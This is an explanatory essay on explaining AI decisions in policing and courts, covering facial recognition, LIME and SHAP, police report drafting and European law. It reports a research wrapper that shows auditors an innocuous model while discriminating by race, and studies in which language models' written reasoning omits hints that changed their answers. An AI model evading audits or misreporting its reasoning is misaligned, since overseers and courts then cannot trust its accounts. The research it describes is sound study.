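Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court, which ruled in April 2026 that it was lawful. The court declined to consider how the force might use the technology in future, and described the claim of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police gave officers too much freedom over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, but accepted that police policies could provide a legal basis without a new statute if they contained enough safeguards.

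The High Court's judgment is compatible with *Osorio*. Meredith considered what an officer may do with a single match. The High Court considered whether a police force may run the cameras under its policy, and did not decide whether the officers should have believed Thompson sooner.

According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the force says that its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in 2025 and gave 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 faces. Someone whom officers have just stopped would instead need to know what share of alerts are false. The force also reports more than 2,100 arrests with the technology's help since the start of 2024, or about 900 a year if they came at a steady rate. Since a correct alert need not lead to an arrest, at most about one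 alert in 75 was false.

Even one in 75 is far better than the Reno guard's experience, but that rate does not measure the accuracy of searches for an unknown person. The Metropolitan Police also run such searches, comparing suspects in shop surveillance footage with crime databases that may not include the culprit. Nor do the 12 false alerts show how many wanted people the street cameras missed. A force that wants few false alerts can set a high threshold and accept that some wanted people will walk past unnoticed.

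The force has since reported 173 arrests from a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. Thompson pledged in April to appeal, and in late May Ball wrote that the High Court's ruling might still be overturned.

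## Experiments on explanations computed after the decision

Face recognition systems give no readable reason for a match, and developers try to fill such gaps with explanations produced afterward. Between 2018 and 2022, several laboratory experiments found that popular explanation methods could produce convincing explanations that did not match how the model worked. More recent research has looked for ways to tell good explanations from bad ones.

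### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a single output. They don't require the model's code or weights. They alter the details of the case, measure how the output changes and attribute part of the output to each input.

Suppose a secret model scores people from 0 to 100 using only two facts:

| | No earlier arrest | Earlier arrest |
|---|---|---|
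| 25 or over | 20 | 40 |
| Under 25 | 30 | 70 |

A 20-year-old with an earlier arrest scores 70. SHAP compares him with a background group, here one older person with no arrest and a score of 20, and divides the 50-point difference between his age and his arrest. If SHAP changes the age first, the score rises by 10, and adding the arrest then raises it by 40. In the opposite order, the arrest adds 20 and the age adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders and credits 20 points to his age and 30 to the arrest.

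LIME creates altered versions of the man, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It looks for the formula with the smallest error:

error = Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]²

Here x′ is an altered version, f is the model, g is the simple formula and π is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the real man. LIME also penalises complicated formulas, which does not matter with two inputs. If the weights are 1 for the man himself, 0.5 for the versions with one change and 0.25 for the version with two, the best formula adds about 23 points for his age and 33 for the arrest.

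Now suppose that 35 or more counts as high risk, and that the arrest turns out to belong to someone else. A judge who subtracts SHAP's 30 points for the arrest will conclude that the man would still have scored 40, or 37 with LIME's figure. Both scores are high, but the table shows that his score without the arrest is 30, which is not. The arithmetic is correct in both methods, but the model adds 20 extra points only when both facts are present. SHAP splits those points between the two facts, and LIME fits a linear model, which can't represent points that depend on the combination.

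The choice of background also affects the explanation. If the older person had an earlier arrest too, SHAP would attribute 30 points to the man's age and none to his arrest, although nothing about him or the model had changed.

### A wrapper that hid race from the explanation

Explanation methods such as LIME query a model with artificial cases, some of which look nothing like real people. LIME adds random noise to the inputs, so it may query the model about someone with 2.7 earlier arrests. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to build a model that discriminates in practice but appears unbiased when these methods are used to explain it. They imagined a dishonest developer who must let regulators query the model but wants to hide how it works.

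Their wrapper, e, contains two models and a detector that guesses whether a case is real:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case

e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks artificial

They tried it on three sets of data, including ProPublica's COMPAS records on Broward County defendants. They did not test COMPAS itself. For these defendants, f labelled every African-American high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The innocuous model, ψ, used only a made-up input that had nothing to do with race. The wrapper usually pushed the sensitive input out of first place in the explanation:

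| Data | What f used | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The percentages are shares of the test cases. In one LIME explanation of a defendant's score, race had a coefficient of −0.42 before the researchers added the wrapper. Afterwards, the coefficient for race was 0, and the made-up input had a coefficient of magnitude 0.42.

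The deception worked less well against SHAP than the table suggests. The LIME wrapper matched f on every real test case, but the SHAP wrapper did so for only 91 per cent of the defendants and 75 per cent of the communities. In the other cases its detector had misclassified real data as artificial, so the wrapper actually used the innocuous rule. When ψ used two made-up inputs instead of one, the wrapper hid race from SHAP for only 67 per cent of the defendants.

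A regulator could have caught this wrapper without any explanation method by sorting its real outputs by race. Reviewing the source code would probably have exposed it too. A subtler bias would be harder to spot in the outputs, and regulators often ask for explanations because they can't see the code.

### Wrong answers about honest models

SHAP can mislead even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Suppose a risk score is 60 at age 20, rises to 70 at 25 and falls to 30 by 50. If SHAP compares a 20-year-old man with a 50-year-old, it attributes 30 extra points to his age. He might reasonably expect his score to fall as he gets older, but it will rise for the next five years. The comparison with a 50-year-old doesn't show him the effect of a small change in age, which is what he wanted to know.

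Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their result covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the background average, and which treat each input separately when the inputs do not interact. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using such a method to infer whether raising an input would raise or lower the output may be no better than random guessing.

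To measure how often the failures they had proved possible actually occur, the researchers trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them about crime. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the score by design, so a vendor who points this out gives poor evidence that the explanation is accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property built in trivially pass a test for it. In the example above, 20 and 30 add up to exactly 50, but both figures mislead the judge.

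### Heat maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains the network should change completely as the network loses its learned weights.

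Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several groups of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. Two simpler methods, GradCAM and the plain gradient, passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

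Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. This may be why people found them convincing, since a map that outlines the bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

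Later studies narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified does react to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result also depends on the images. Its tests used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

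That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help much with a police photograph in which one face fills the frame, because almost any map that traces outlines will highlight the eyes and mouth. Covering parts of the face with a grey patch is safer in this respect, because it measures the network's response, which would change if the weights were random.

### Six methods and one prediction

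A defendant's expert and the prosecution's expert may choose different methods to explain the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on several models. One was a neural network they had trained to use seven facts about a defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, to predict whether COMPAS would rate the defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the importance of these facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

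Explanation methods tended to disagree at least as much about the neural network as about a simple statistical formula, and even more about a model that sorted news articles, where every word is an input. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated patches of the picture as inputs.

The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. In a separate study, they asked academics and data scientists which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

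LIME and SHAP attributed different numbers of points to the 20-year-old's arrest because they were calculating different things, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. An expert who says only that the arrest was "important" hides that difference from the court.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a court would still need to test their explanations against the model.

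### Equally accurate models with different premises

A model that does well in a validation study may still depend on the wrong thing. Suppose the people in the test records who missed a court date are exactly the people with no fixed address. Model A predicts reoffending from missed court dates, and model B predicts it from lack of a fixed address. They make the same prediction for every test record, so they are equally accurate. But if a woman with a permanent home misses a hearing because she is in hospital, model A rates her high-risk and model B does not.

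*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such overlapping inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking must put missed dates first for model A and addresses first for model B, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

This instability is less damaging in court than it sounds, because a defendant only needs a faithful explanation of the one model that scored him. It does matter if the vendor retrains the model, because the new version could be just as accurate but use a different premise, and an explanation of the old version may then be wrong about the new one.

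A related problem is *shortcut learning*, in which a model succeeds for a reason its designers did not intend. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a model that might use a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. If one hospital has sicker patients and marks its images, the watermark does predict disease, so the model will score well on test images from the same source but fail elsewhere. A program that looks for guns in surveillance footage could fail in the same way if most of its training pictures of guns came from one camera.

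*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are correct about the world from those that are correct about the model. If a model relied on a watermark in a medical image, a map that highlights the lungs is not faithful to the model, even if it looks sensible to a doctor.

### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the inputs it names and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But there are several ways to do this, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

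A small example shows how two of those tests come apart. Suppose a model adds 60 points for an earlier arrest or an earlier conviction, counting them only once, and 30 for being under 25. A 20-year-old with both an arrest and a conviction scores 90. One explanation names the arrest as the reason and another names his age:

| Named reason | Score with only this fact | Score without this fact |
|---|---|---|
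| Earlier arrest | 60 | 90 |
| Age under 25 | 30 | 60 |

A *sufficiency* test keeps only the fact named in the explanation and measures how close the output stays to the original. It ranks the arrest above his age, because the arrest alone gives 60 and his age alone gives 30, compared with the original 90. A *comprehensiveness* test deletes the named fact and measures how much the output changes. It ranks his age above the arrest, because deleting the arrest changes nothing while the conviction remains.

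If police recorded the arrest by mistake, the defendant needs the second test, which shows that correcting the record will not change his score. If the arrest and the conviction both belong to another man with the same name, the tester should delete both, and the score falls to 30. Changing only one fact at a time would not reveal this drop.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a test must justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this to American lenders, who must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open.

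Testing an explanation on altered cases also requires deciding which alterations are fair. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have been trained on that kind of alteration. The second condition would rule out the person with 2.7 arrests unless the developers had trained the model on such cases. This condition is sensible, but an expert often cannot meet it because most existing models were not trained with explanations in mind.

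*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies these tests to 116 features inside a model, which are patterns of activity that researchers had isolated in the network. The researchers used SHAP to calculate each feature's importance, then changed the feature's strength and measured the effect. SHAP's ranking of importance scored 0.256 with a linear classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its prediction of the effect's direction scored −0.054, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the classifier's own weights scored 0.410. A court would usually want the direction first, because a defendant needs to know whether a fact counted for or against him.

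### Following the computation inside an image classifier

LIME and SHAP usually work from inputs and outputs alone. Another approach is to find the parts of a network that do a particular job, called a *circuit*. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for large image classifiers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They started with pictures of an object, such as a revolver, and used software to replace the object with plausible background. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the signal passing between the network's components for the original picture with the signal for the edited one. If this barely affected the answer, they dropped the connection. The remaining connections formed the circuit.

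In one classifier, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recognise the objects nearly perfectly. The researchers also looked for the circuit behind a known weakness, which is that a misleading word written on a picture can make some classifiers name the word instead of the object. Large lettering fooled one model 39.1 per cent of the time, and weakening the signal through the relevant circuit cut this to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Interfering with random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the researchers had found connections that cause the mistake.

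This is much stronger evidence than a heat map that merely looks right, but the circuit describes how the network recognises revolvers in general, while a defendant would ask about one decision on one picture. It also reveals little about shortcuts in the background. To isolate the object, the researchers deliberately kept the background the same in both pictures, so connections that respond only to the background make no difference and are left out of the circuit. A defence expert may suspect that the network used the background and could paint it out to check, but an expert without that suspicion would have no reason to try.

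The method also does not find a unique circuit. When the researchers repeated the search for the same object with different pictures, the overlap between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues think the network can do the same job in several partly overlapping ways, just as either the arrest or the conviction could supply 60 points.

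*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a basic problem for the whole field. Its title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from AI, where methods for reading a network's internal computation found plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

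It recommends running the same analysis on random copies of the network. Suppose an expert claims to have found a circuit and measures how well it accounts for the output. If it does better than the circuits found in all 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. This test rules out some false discoveries with little effort, but it does not establish that the circuit is the only explanation, since a different circuit in the trained network might pass too.

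### Questions that after-the-fact methods can answer

The best defence of these methods is that they work when someone asks a precise question. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that asking which inputs were "important" is too vague, and that methods give different answers because they measure different things. They consider two other kinds of explanation much clearer, *counterfactual explanations*, which identify what would have to change to get a different output, and *anchors*, which are rules that cover similar cases with the same output.

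Counterfactual and anchor explanations both work well on the first example. The counterfactual is that without the arrest, the 20-year-old would have scored 30 and not counted as high-risk. The anchor is that anyone with an earlier arrest is high-risk, because even an older person with one scores 40. His age therefore could not have changed his label, although SHAP attributed 20 of the 50 points to it. If he wants to contest the label, he should focus on the arrest.

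Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their proofs. They recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times on altered cases. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can test whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. This assumes that the output cannot jump suddenly when a pixel changes slightly. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a handful of suspected premises but not for every pixel in a photograph.

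Rerunning COMPAS with the disputed entry changed would have settled the dispute over Glenn Rodríguez's form. The result of such a test is reliable only if the expert uses the same software version, settings and threshold, and changes any other entries that depend on the mistake. If the expert uses LIME, SHAP or a heat map instead, it makes sense to check first whether the method can find the rule in a model whose rule is known. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found in a controlled comparison that no method was best under all conditions, so a method's reputation is not enough.

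Changing one entry to another realistic value also makes a deception like Slack and colleagues' harder. Their wrapper had to detect an artificial case before it could return the innocuous answer, but a real person's record with one corrected fact looks much like any other record.

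## Language models in police work and the reasons they give

Explaining a risk score or a face recognition match requires a separate method such as SHAP or a heat map. A *language model*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, can write reasons for its own output in fluent English. American police use language models to draft reports, and officers in an English force used one to look up facts about football supporters. If a sentence from such a model later matters in court, the model's own account of where the sentence came from is poor evidence.

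### From a body camera to a police report

Draft One is a report-writing program from Axon, an American company that sells body cameras and Taser weapons. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and speech recognition software transcribes it. The officer then selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. Draft One analyses the transcript and suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes in reply. A language model combines the transcript and notes into a narrative, written in the first person by default. In departments that use Axon's own records software, Draft One also uses what the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report form.

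Draft One's model does not process the video, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group that investigated the product in 2025. A gesture or smell that nobody mentions aloud is therefore missing from the transcript. Draft One sometimes marks such gaps with a bracketed placeholder, and Axon advises officers to describe what they see while the camera is running.

The officer must check the draft and sign a statement that it matches their recollection. To make sure officers read it, a department can have Draft One insert absurd sentences that they must delete, such as one about a spy network of squirrels. It can also require them to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer can meet this requirement without correcting a false sentence. Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, though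 a department can turn it on for both.

### Drafts that Axon did not keep

EFF found that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager said nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors. That seems right, because officers can at least try to remember why they typed a sentence, but they may never have known where a sentence in a finished draft came from.

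The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but little else. Some departments could not list the reports drafted this way. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

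In response to new laws, Axon has since offered departments an option to keep the original draft, scheduled for December 2025. The option is off by default. It saves the text as the officer saw it before inserting it into the report, but not the edited versions. Draft One still does not store the notes an officer types or dictates beforehand. It records only that the officer provided some.

### What California requires

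In October 2025, California passed SB 524, one of the laws that require police to disclose their use of AI. The California Legislature listed the state's public defenders' association as the source of the bill. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that language models often produce made-up information and that a police report can influence whether someone loses their freedom.

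The law created California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which imposes four main duties when police use AI to write an official report:

- The report must name the program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage they used.

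The law defines the first draft as the text that AI alone produced. A defence lawyer who obtains this draft can compare it with the final report to see what the officer changed, even though the law does not require a log of edits. Utah's law is weaker. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer and an accuracy check by the officer.

California's law does not mention the officer's notes. It is also unclear which text counts as the first draft if an officer generates one, adds a detail and generates another. The law refers to the first draft created, while Axon's guide describes the saved text as the version the officer reviewed before inserting it. Axon's settings can delete a draft before the report is deleted, for example when the department deletes the recording, so a California department has to configure them carefully.

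The definition of AI covers programs that write narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation. It does not seem to cover a general chatbot when an officer asks it a factual question and copies the answer into a document.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made this kind of mistake before a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force wanted to keep Maccabi's supporters away, and on 16 October the safety group that advises the city council agreed. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October and received a written police report. In it, police wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

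The chief inspector of constabulary investigated. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) writes that one interviewee attributed the sentence to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

The force took some time to admit this. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable told MPs on 1 December that the mistake came from "social media scraping", not AI. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the source was a Google search. He then wrote to correct himself. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, which officers had used without authorisation, but criticised him for not finding out.

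The invented match did not cause the original decision, because the police report containing it came eight days later. Copilot may still have influenced the decision. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October, sent before the decision, included some information from an AI search about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in 2024. The letter said that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, and that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown them in. The committee does not specify which claims in the letter came from AI.

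People also made mistakes without using Copilot. According to the report of 24 October, 5,000 police officers had been on duty in Amsterdam. The chief constable later called this a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned the figure of 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. A member of the safety group could not tell from the report that one false statement came from a language model and another from a person. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence staff, whose job included validating it.

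### Why a model's explanation is more text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose an officer asks a driver, "Do you mind if I look in the boot?" and the driver replies, "Yeah." The draft report so far reads "The driver". The model might give "agreed" a probability of 60 per cent and "refused" 15 per cent. If it selects "agreed", the report records consent to a search, although the driver may have meant that he did mind. The calculation involves billions of multiplications, which the program does not normally record.

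If the officer then asks why the draft says "agreed", the model generates its answer the same way, with the question added to the text. It might reply that the driver said yes when the officer asked for permission. That reply is a likely continuation of the conversation whether or not it describes how the model produced that word. The network processes the earlier text again, so some of the same internal numbers can affect the reply, but the reply doesn't have to describe them. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, the reply involves no test of the model.

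*Reasoning models* write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This working is more promising as evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as part of the input for the answer. Researchers have to test experimentally whether it includes the premises that determined the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning left out

One way to test whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its answer is to plant a premise and see whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint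 tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign that an explanation was faithful.

Both models date from early 2025. Young ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model changed its answer to the suggested one, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. He then measured:

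acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of added text:

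| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question data contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone accessed the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

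The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the method of judging it. The keyword search counted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The gap of 43 percentage points probably arose because the models usually mentioned the professor but often did not present his opinion as a reason. For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a newer version of the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

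Some models may also have changed their answers for reasons other than the hint. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If 3 per cent of answers had switched to the suggested option by chance, about 180 of the 650 cases in the first row would be due to chance, and a model would be right not to mention the hint in those. Removing them would raise the rate for that hint from 35.5 to about 49 per cent, while the same correction would raise the rate for the last hint only from 79 to 84 per cent. Chance could therefore explain some of the difference between hints, but probably not most of it.

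People who use these models often see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and the final answer about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and 0 per cent. Young's suggestion that the models systematically suppress the information seems too strong, because they were told to select exactly one answer, and there is no particular reason to mention a hint in a short reply. But whatever the reason for the omission, an officer who reads only the reply will not learn of the hint.

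Neither experiment asked a model to write up a police encounter, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for police reports. But the experiments do show that a model can give plausible reasoning that leaves out something that changed its answer.

### What written reasoning can still reveal

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on three fairly small models, that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option C, and the arguments it then writes about C might really determine its answer. This is a fair objection to treating the acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. But the professor's opinion would still be a decision premise that a defendant would want to know about.

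A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model works out a deadline by writing that 14 days after 3 March is 17 March. If a tester changes the first date to 4 March and the model then answers 18 March, the answer depends on the date in the written reasoning. Young describes similar experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short and inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. A court would therefore need a test on the task in question rather than a general assurance about the model.

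Outsiders usually cannot examine the raw reasoning of the most capable commercial models, because the developers hide it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave such models a custom tool that led them to write out intermediate steps. The paper acknowledges that these steps could be rationalisations, so it first compared the method's results with the visible reasoning of open models. In mathematics, science and programming, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, worked out elementary steps internally and wrote down only the crucial ones. If it does the same with a police transcript, a reader could follow the main argument and still miss a basic error, such as attributing the word "yeah" to the wrong person.

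Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can compare them with the reasoning it writes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks both as the reasoning proceeds. Their trends were more similar when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. The study represents the written reasoning by how often each word occurs, which is a crude measure. A defence expert could not use the method without access to the model's internals.

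A model's stated reasons are more useful as pointers to evidence that someone can check than as explanations of its choices. If a model's draft report says that a driver "agreed", an officer could ask which line of the transcript supports that word and then listen to the recording at that point. If the driver sounds reluctant, the officer can correct the report. This does not establish why the model chose the word, but a judge deciding whether the driver consented mainly needs to know what he said and how he said it.

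### One sentence and its possible sources

Suppose an officer stops a car, searches it and files a report written with Draft One. The report includes the sentence, "I saw a bag of white powder on the passenger seat, so I searched the car." The bag could help justify the search if the officer saw it through the window, but not if he found it after he had started searching. On the recording, he says "white powder here" shortly after a car door opens.

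The model could have put the events in the wrong order, or the officer could have described them that way himself. To find out, a defence lawyer would look for the earliest record that places the powder before the search:

| Earliest record with this order of events | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The recording | The officer's words at the scene |
| The transcript, but not the recording | A speech recognition error |
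| The officer's notes or the report form | The officer, after the event |
| The first draft | The language model |
| The final report | The officer's editing |

If the first draft has the events in the right order and the final report does not, the officer changed the order. If the first draft already has them in the wrong order, the lawyer needs to know what the officer entered beforehand. If the log shows that he gave no notes, and neither the transcript nor the report form puts the powder first, the error almost certainly came from the model. If it shows that he did, the lawyer cannot tell whether he or the model made the error, because Draft One did not save the notes. A department can comply fully with California's law and still be unable to answer this question.

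An expert could rerun the model, say 50 times, on the same transcript without the officer's notes. If 30 of the drafts put the powder before the search, the model readily makes this mistake. If none do, the notes are the more likely source of the mistake. Neither result is proof. The expert would also need to use the same model version and settings, which California's law does not expressly require the department to record.

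The video may settle the matter if it shows the passenger seat before the door opened. Otherwise the court will rely heavily on the officer's testimony. He may honestly remember seeing the bag first, but he also read and signed a draft that said so, which could have influenced his memory. The model's explanation would add little, because it could correctly cite the words "white powder here" in the transcript as the basis for the sentence without revealing that the officer said them after the door had opened.

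## European law on explaining police systems

European Union law gives people rights to information about automated decisions that affect them, but they can demand much less from the police than from a phone company that has refused them a contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data, while the Law Enforcement Directive sets separate rules for police and other criminal justice authorities. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for certain AI systems. All three must comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy in court.

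### Fixed criteria for screening air passengers

Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send a government unit the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people, and may also apply "pre-determined criteria" to find people whom nobody suspects yet. An article of 8 May 2023 on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, quotes the European Commission as explaining that these criteria come from past and current investigations and are used to identify passengers who fit abstract profiles.

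A Belgian human rights group challenged its country's version of the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court reasoned that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their process, criteria or weightings without human intervention or review.

Their second reason was that AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched a passenger. Staff must review every match by hand before passing it to the police, and self-learning systems could make that review pointless. The passenger could also lose the right to an effective remedy, particularly the chance to argue that the result was discriminatory.

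Suppose a unit gives 2 points for paying in cash, 2 for returning within two days and 1 for booking the day before, and treats a score of 4 or more as a match. A passenger who did all three scores 5. If she can prove that the airline recorded the payment wrongly, her score falls to 3 and she no longer matches. If the program adjusted its own points every night, cash might count for only 1 by the time of her hearing, and perhaps nobody would know what it had counted for on the day she flew.

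Reviewing matches by hand is essential because most are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the automated stage picked out. The court also required the criteria to include facts in a passenger's favour, so the unit in the example might deduct points from someone who flies the same route every month for work. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of their ethnic origin, religion or another protected characteristic.

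The passenger might not get to see the criteria at first. The authorities only have to make sure that she can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. She must be able to as well, unless State security is at risk. So she might learn early on that her method of payment counted, but only find out in court that correcting it would bring her below 4 points.

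### Whether the reasoning covers other police systems

The court's two reasons apply to different kinds of system:

| | People can read the rules | Nobody can read the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules stay fixed until people change them | A published risk formula | A trained face recognition network |
| Rules change without human review | A points score that updates itself | A network that keeps learning in use |

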